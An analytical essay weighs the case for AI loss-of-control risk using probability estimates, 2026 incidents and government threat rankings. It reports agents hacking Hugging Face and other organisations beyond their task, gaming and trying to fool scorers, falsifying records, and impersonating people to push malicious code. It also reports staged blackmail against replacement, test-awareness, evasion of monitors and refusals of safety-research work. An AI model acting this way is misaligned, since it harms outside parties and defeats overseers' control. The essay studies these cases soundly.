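Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where a system can tell when it is being tested, because good behaviour on small jobs is then less reliable evidence of how it will behave on large ones. AI companies are also an exception to the slow spread of AI, since their engineers can use a new model before customers receive it. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. A dangerous system might therefore first get the chance to cause harm inside the company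 that made it, long before hospitals or power stations had decided whether to trust it.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think, as many people first do, that someone could simply switch off a superintelligent system. Such a system would have a reason to prevent its shutdown, since being off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It might also send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

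An AI system would find it harder to copy itself than their comparison with computer viruses suggests. A virus is small and runs on an ordinary computer, but a frontier model needs a large amount of specialised hardware, which somebody owns and pays for. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not yet reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A superintelligent system might well manage these steps, but people could still notice the chips and electricity that many copies would use.

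An off switch is a good safeguard for a system that runs in one data centre and that people already distrust. It helps much less if nobody knows anything is wrong. It may also fail if a country's hospitals and power grid have come to depend on the system, because switching it off would itself cause a disaster. And if an AI system expected people to shut it down, both sides could have a reason to act first, a situation that Rendall and colleagues compare to a security dilemma between states.

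### Permanent harm to the whole species

People could permanently lose control of the world without any single AI system ruling it. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world now, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in their future. Many AI systems could likewise compete with one another while leaving people with almost no say in theirs. These systems might gain power by making or stealing money, hacking, persuading voters, or controlling automated factories and weapons.

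Carlsmith stresses that each of these routes has limits. Developing new technology can require laboratories and factories that are hard to hide. A system that beats the best individual worker may still lose to a large organisation with its own AI. He also expects people to have better defences by the time such systems exist, so he does not think an AI system seeking power would necessarily get it.

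Fearon describes limits that would apply even to superintelligence. If a general chooses between two plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no adversary can know the plan before the toss, because the information is not available. AI also cannot predict exactly how a war will turn out, since too many small events affect it. And a brilliant weapon design still depends on factories and on thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Fearon uses these points to argue that AI would not let one state disarm a nuclear rival, but they also apply to AI acting for itself.

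Sceptics also complain that the scenarios are vague. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed them as "sci-fi", according to the Los Angeles Times. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, has admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a beginner who plays a strong chess program can be confident that he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him.

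The chess comparison shows that it can be reasonable to predict an outcome without describing in detail how it would come about. It is less convincing as evidence that AI would win, because chess players start with equal forces, whereas people would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. The limits Fearon describes make a sudden takeover hard to believe, but they would offer less protection if people had spent twenty years handing those assets over to AI that seemed to be working well.

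Some philosophers question whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. If sufficiently intelligent beings converge on the right values, an AI-run future might be good. Carlsmith doubts they would converge, because improving a program whose goal is to lose at chess does not change its goal to winning. He allows that people might one day be right to share power with AI systems, especially conscious ones, but thinks they should choose this deliberately and not have it forced on them.

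### Multiplying the probabilities

The argument's conclusion needs all five premises, so one can estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The first is the probability that people build the capable agents, and the second is the probability that these agents have unintended goals if people do build them.

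Carlsmith's first two premises correspond roughly to the first premise here. He gives them probabilities of 0.65 and 0.80, which multiply to 52 per cent, and the table uses that number as a starting point. The other numbers in the table are illustrations that nobody has proposed as estimates.

| Premise | Each 10 points lower | Starting figures | Each 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build very capable AI agents | 42% | 52% | 62% |
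| The agents have unintended goals | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Those goals lead them to seek power | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| People do not correct this in time | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| The result is permanent and species-wide | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **All five** | **1.7%** | **4.7%** | **10.9%** |

The people in the left and right columns differ by only 20 percentage points on each premise, but one thinks the catastrophe is more than six times as likely as the other does. Someone who gave every premise a probability of 90 per cent would put the catastrophe at 59 per cent. Being certain of a single premise changes the total less. Carlsmith's figures for building capable agents may look low to the many researchers who now expect AGI within a decade, but raising the middle column's figure from 52 to 100 per cent only brings the total to 9 per cent.

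Carlsmith's own total in 2021 was about 5 per cent by 2070, an estimate he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Since his first two premises came to 52 per cent, the original total implies about 10 per cent for the remaining four together if the first two hold. This conditional figure is the better one to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because their claim is also conditional. They think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

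Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an author can lower the overall probability by splitting the argument into more premises. Five premises at 80 per cent each give 33 per cent, and ten at 80 per cent give 11 per cent, even if both lists describe the same events.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. Someone thinking about today's chatbots might say that developers have only a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious problem. But the estimate should be for a system that is more capable than the developers and has a reason to hide the problem. If their chance of missing it is then 60 per cent, the total probability doubles.

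Carlsmith accepts that both biases are possible, and he tried to counter them by restating the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, so his total leaves out some of the risk. But he thinks a single overall guess can err in the opposite direction, by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong. He also suspects that his own number may be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

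Because the total is so sensitive, the multiplication is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding how worried to be. Rose Hadshar examined the evidence for several of Carlsmith's premises in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. Better evidence is easiest to get on unintended goals and whether people catch them, because researchers can study both in existing systems.

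## What tests and incidents show about loss of control

Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether AI systems act on unintended goals came from staged experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic published one in which models handled the email of a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The result is relevant to the premise that survival helps with most goals, but it is poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary work, because Anthropic had written the story so that the model had few other ways to prevent its replacement.

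In July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Their behaviour is less surprising because they were being tested on hacking, but no one had designed the tests to tempt them into attacking outsiders.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let many of them run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

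Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products, according to its August technical report.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Many agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat rather than giving up.

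The agents shared a service that supplied them with software, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for others. METR investigated with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks.

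But the agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The attack grew out of this project. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloading four private code repositories. Many of the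 agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

The main evidence about motive is the reasoning text that these models write as they work. METR used AI to classify this text for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted a better score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune (2026)).

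Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

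This is strong evidence that training can give AI goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. The agent took control of more of the computer than OpenAI had intended, changed the time and earned the reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run. OpenAI wanted agents to be persistent, but had not noticed that it was also rewarding them for ignoring the limits of a task.

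The evidence is mixed on the next premise, that most goals give a system reason to gain resources and keep running. The agents collected resources, and 66 of the 100 that METR classified showed a general interest in credentials or shared computing, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

The agents were much less protective of their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their runs, because the results might help the others. One had a large budget left but agreed to finish early, reasoning that its chance of a good score was already close to zero. This counts against the idea that such systems have a general urge to survive. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because that theory predicts self-preservation only where it serves the goal, and because the model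 still exists after a run ends.

### How OpenAI found out

The fourth premise is that people may not notice or correct the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings. Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again leaving messages, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board within about a day.

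This fits Carlsmith's worry that people will fix the misbehaviour they have seen but not its cause. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood why the message board mattered.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it had ended, while investigating another break-in. By then, agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI stopped the tests that day and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. So OpenAI regained control, but Hugging Face had already had to defend itself.

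Concealment would have made the problem harder to correct. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained records that agents had falsified, all of them in small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. But METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

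OpenAI says its normal product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, agents with those safeguards (the usual instructions and software) broke into outside systems less than a hundredth as often as agents without them. This is more reassuring about the products customers use than about AI companies' own research, where new models run first and staff often run models without those safeguards.

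### The British tests

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, a similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

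In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut everything down within an hour.

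AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the agents had not escaped from anything. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the systems the agents could attack but did not say how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it appear that the agent could not succeed without going beyond the task. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

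Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Both incidents support the premise about unintended goals, because in each a system rewarded for results used methods its operators would have forbidden. In the British case, the agents also deceived people, which was rare in the Hugging Face transcripts.

AISI later tested this behaviour in simulations that could not affect real people. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web. Skill may explain part of the gap, since a better hacker completes more of the attacks it starts. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*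 notes that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without it, which greater skill does not explain.

OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Both findings could be right, because Astra may be more careful than Sol in everyday work but more likely to overstep in a long hacking exercise. A single alignment score would hide that difference.

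Other companies have had similar incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### When a model recognises a test

Good test results are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it knows it is in a test. In a variant of its 2025 blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

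Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If it cannot tell the tests from real work, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 similar real tasks. If it recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in every 100. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on how often it would misbehave in real work.

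This affects some of the most reassuring evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often openly refused to do the work. Open refusal is much easier to deal with than secret sabotage. But the value of these findings depends on whether the models thought the work was real.

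Reading a model's reasoning text only partly solves the problem. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). This shows that Astra can evade monitoring, but does not show whether it would do so without being told to. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable, and wants auditing methods that do not depend on the reasoning text.

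Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may attack a "company" it would leave alone if it knew the company was real. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed this, and calls the evidence mixed. An agent that cannot tell a real company from an invented one is still dangerous, but better information might correct its mistake.

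The Hugging Face agents plainly knew they were in a test, since they spent days trying to fool its scorer. They seem to have thought it was testing whether they could get the flag, not how they behaved. Recognising a test therefore improves behaviour only if the model also expects its behaviour to be assessed.

### From these incidents to human extinction

Sceptics emphasise how much people contributed to these incidents. The developer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off (Willison, 2026). People chose hacking as the task, removed the safeguards and, in some cases, set problems that had no legitimate solution. If those conditions caused the behaviour, better testing practice should prevent most of it. AISI and OpenAI have since tightened their controls. The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to apply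 the rates from these tests to ordinary use. It is less reassuring about the future, because companies under pressure will keep making mistakes when they set up tests, and more capable agents may do more damage as a result.

The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the developers of staging one to show off how powerful their models were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and gone to the police before anyone named OpenAI. The British case came from a government body that sells no models.

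A stronger objection concerns the last premise, that the result would be permanent and affect the whole species. Security researchers who reject the extinction scenarios, such as Guerrero-Saade, can point out that neither incident came close to one. The agents depended on computers that their operators controlled, and stopped when the operators shut those computers down. No agent is known to have set up a lasting copy of itself elsewhere or tried to gain power over people for any purpose beyond its task. Neither incident was a loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI and AISI regained control without extreme cost. The incidents would count only under the broader definition, which covers systems that developers can still shut down.

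The incidents show that capable agents will sometimes knowingly exceed their authority, and in large numbers, to finish a task. A catastrophe would also require agents with longer-term goals, a way for them to keep running against their operators' wishes, and people who failed to respond to many more warnings. In October 2025, in its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic rated that risk very low but not negligible. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it made that assessment before the incidents of 2026.

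METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI, and METR could not run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

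## How governments, experts and the public rank these threats

The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed anyone, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Some people still rank loss of control above every other danger from AI, while many official lists begin with cyber-attack or biological weapons. People who agree on the evidence can rank the threats differently because rankings can measure different things.

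### What a ranking measures

A government can rank threats by how likely they are, how much harm they would do, how soon they could happen, or how much it could do about them. Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 20 per cent chance of a terrorist attack that kills 10,000 people, and a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. The attack is 40 times as likely, but the disaster has more expected deaths. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 2,000 for the attack and 40 million for the disaster, which is 20,000 times as many. The disaster would still rank first by this measure if its chance were only one in three million.

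That result is a reason to be wary of the method. For an event that has never happened, nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 200 from a chance of one in three million. Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until the expected gain favours handing over the wallet. In the same way, anyone could move a disaster to the top of a government's list by claiming it would do more harm.

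This objection is strongest against probabilities that are tiny or invented. Carlsmith's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, about 5 per cent and later more than 10 per cent, are not tiny. But he called the first estimate highly unstable, so a government could reasonably take the danger seriously without basing its whole ranking of threats on his number.

Ranking the threats by how much a government can reduce them may give a different order. Halving the chance of the terrorist attack would save 1,000 expected lives. Cutting the chance of the disaster from 0.5 to 0.49 per cent would save 800,000, but only if someone knew how to do it. Urgency also depends on how long precautions take, so a threat ten years away is already urgent if the precautions take ten years.

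National security officials often define risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a formula that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI. Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk would more than triple. The formula fits loss of control less well, as the Federation partly acknowledges. Poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but it may also turn the system into a threat, so an analyst cannot estimate the two separately.

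The Federation also sorts people by what they expect AI to become. Those who think it is mostly hype worry about fraud and wasted investment. Those who see it as a normal technology, like electricity, worry about careless adoption and about dangerous abilities reaching more people. Those who expect AI to become an autonomous power worry about loss of control and about who will hold the power. This explains a good deal of the disagreement. Two people could care equally about human survival and use the same arithmetic, and one would still put loss of control first while the other left it off the list. (The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the Federation's work.)

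### What the official lists contain

The first international statement on the dangers of frontier AI came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They named two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", without saying which was worse, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration leaves out military weapons and commits the participants to nothing beyond further cooperation.

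The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more practical effect. It requires the makers of the most capable models to assess four risks, which it treats equally: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide whether each risk is acceptable before it releases a model, reduce any that are not, and report serious incidents. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

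The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups dangers by how they arise, starting with malicious use, then malfunctions such as loss of control, then effects on society such as job losses. This order organises the chapters rather than ranking the dangers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute no longer focused on bias or freedom of speech. The government's examples did not include loss of control, but the institute continued to study it, including by testing whether models would sabotage safety research.

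The White House's AI Action Plan is mostly about winning the AI race, but it has a short passage on national security risks from frontier models. The passage lists cyber-attacks first, then chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It does not include loss of control, though the plan calls elsewhere for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Under the plan, a government centre would test models in partnership with their developers, but the plan does not require developers to take part.

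In March, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the American intelligence agencies' latest annual threat assessment to the Senate (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She spoke about drug cartels, terrorism, missiles, hackers and the Arctic before she reached AI. She explained that the assessment follows the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, which begins with the homeland, so the order is not a ranking by severity. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes three broad categories: the homeland, technological challenges and diverse threat vectors.

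Gabbard raised all three threats four months before the Hugging Face attack. She said that AI would probably speed up cyber threats, that it could help design weapons, and that armed forces had already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting. She also said it was critical that people stay in control of how AI is used and of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

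The assessment gives AI much more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did and mostly treats it as something that makes other threats worse, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But it barely covers disinformation, although in 2024 the heads of the agencies warned the Senate about the use of AI in election interference and Russian propaganda. Defense One notes that the Trump administration has since dismantled government efforts against misinformation, while European officials still think the danger is growing. This change is therefore probably due more to politics than to new evidence, and the same could be true of other threats that a government leaves out.

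A national standards committee issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework and revised it in September 2025. The framework groups risks by source into flaws in the technology, harmful applications, and wider effects on society and ethics. It lists cyber-attack and help with weapons of mass destruction under harmful applications. It places loss of human control among the wider effects, but also makes preventing it a general principle. The framework is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

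| Document | Main threats, in the order given | What the order reflects | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and issues of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | No ranking | None binding |
| UK institute's new remit, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attack; fraud and child abuse | Examples of priorities | None on companies |
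| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; manipulation | No ranking | Signatories assess and reduce all four |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyber-attack; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | No stated ranking | Government testing, voluntary for developers |
| China's framework, revised September 2025 | Technical flaws; harmful applications; social and ethical effects, including loss of control | Source of the risk | None binding |
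| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions, including loss of control; effects on society | How harm arises | None |
| US threat assessment as presented, March 2026 | Cyber-attack; human control; weapons design and targeting | National Security Strategy | None |

None of these documents really ranks the three threats, and the order in which they are listed is often not a ranking. But what a government includes and what it makes compulsory do reveal something about its priorities. By that standard, the EU takes loss of control as seriously as biological weapons, at least in its written rules.

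In most of these lists, "weapons" mainly means biological and chemical weapons. Only the American threat assessment includes drones and targeting software, which armies already use. This is partly because the other documents deal with civilian or general-purpose AI, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Governments may also be reluctant to list their own armed forces as a danger.

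### What leaders said in autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI, and the heads of three AI companies spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He also asked governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026)).

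Amodei saw other serious dangers besides loss of control. He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models for both misuse and loss of control. The third executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, talked mainly about cyber-attack. His company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than American models.

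Other leaders that week emphasised the threats closest to them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of "killer robots". A country at war naturally worries first about weapons, so counting the speeches that mention each threat is a bad way to find out which is greatest.

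The company leaders have interests too. The Los Angeles Times reports that some people suspect them of describing terrible scenarios to make their work look more important. A company that wanted only to sell its products would probably not ask governments to license them, but strict rules can also keep out smaller competitors. The leaders' warnings therefore suggest that informed people are worried, but are weak evidence of how worried anyone else should be.

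President Trump had rejected the most extreme warnings nine days earlier. In a series of posts, he called the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the President was denying that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On Johnson's reading, the claim is narrower than it sounds. It does not cover cyber-attack or biological weapons, and many people who worry about loss of control also think extinction within ten years is unlikely.

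Trump softened his tone on precautions almost at once, though he did not withdraw what he had said about AI taking over. Speaking by telephone to a technology conference the same day, he repeated that the danger was a hoax but added that "we have to be a little bit careful" (CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). At the UN on 22 September, he said that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and would watch it closely through the Department of Justice (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A week later, he signed a voluntary safety accord with technology companies.

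His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance, but he did not call them a hoax. The British Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that the companies' warnings were right and that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Kratsios and Miliband disagree mainly about what governments should do, so their disagreement does not show how either would rank the threats.

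Chinese officials have warned about both loss of human control and hostile use of AI. When the Security Council first discussed AI in 2023, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In an article published eleven days earlier, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, emphasised that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking capabilities.

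China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, also urged countries to promote open-source models. This is in tension with Chen's warning, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards against hacking. Beijing may think that spreading Chinese models is worth the risk, or that foreign models are the dangerous ones. What a government promotes can be better evidence of its priorities than the dangers it mentions in speeches.

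### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those invited. In the survey's best-known result, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The range is wide because the group asked the question in several ways.

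The answers depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others, who were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but a difference between 5 and 10 per cent in such answers means very little.

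The same researchers ranked the threats differently when they rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, came next at 73 per cent, level with authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. A powerful AI with badly set goals was not in the top five. These ratings are compatible with their answers on extinction, since a person can be more concerned about a nearly certain harm than about a worse but unlikely one.

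A 2022 forecasting tournament shows that the ranking of threats can depend on the size of the harm. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues report the tournament's estimates from experts and from superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and separately the chance of extinction.

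| Median estimate by 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, experts | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Extinction, experts | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both. Their figures are harder to compare, because specialists in each field judged their own subject and may have exaggerated its importance. The causes also overlap, since AI could help someone engineer a pathogen. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the estimates are now more useful for understanding how people rank threats than for judging the danger.

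The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, even though the tournament gave participants months to argue with each other. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so there is no obvious way to decide which group to believe.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed a broader group of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations in autumn 2025. They rated risks by severity. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, while cyber insecurity ranked sixth for the next two years. The AI category covers almost any harm that AI could do to people, businesses or nature, so we can't tell from the survey how respondents would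 rank loss of control.

### What the public says

American polls show widespread worry about AI, but few include questions comparing the threats. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61 per cent said AI threatened humanity's future. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

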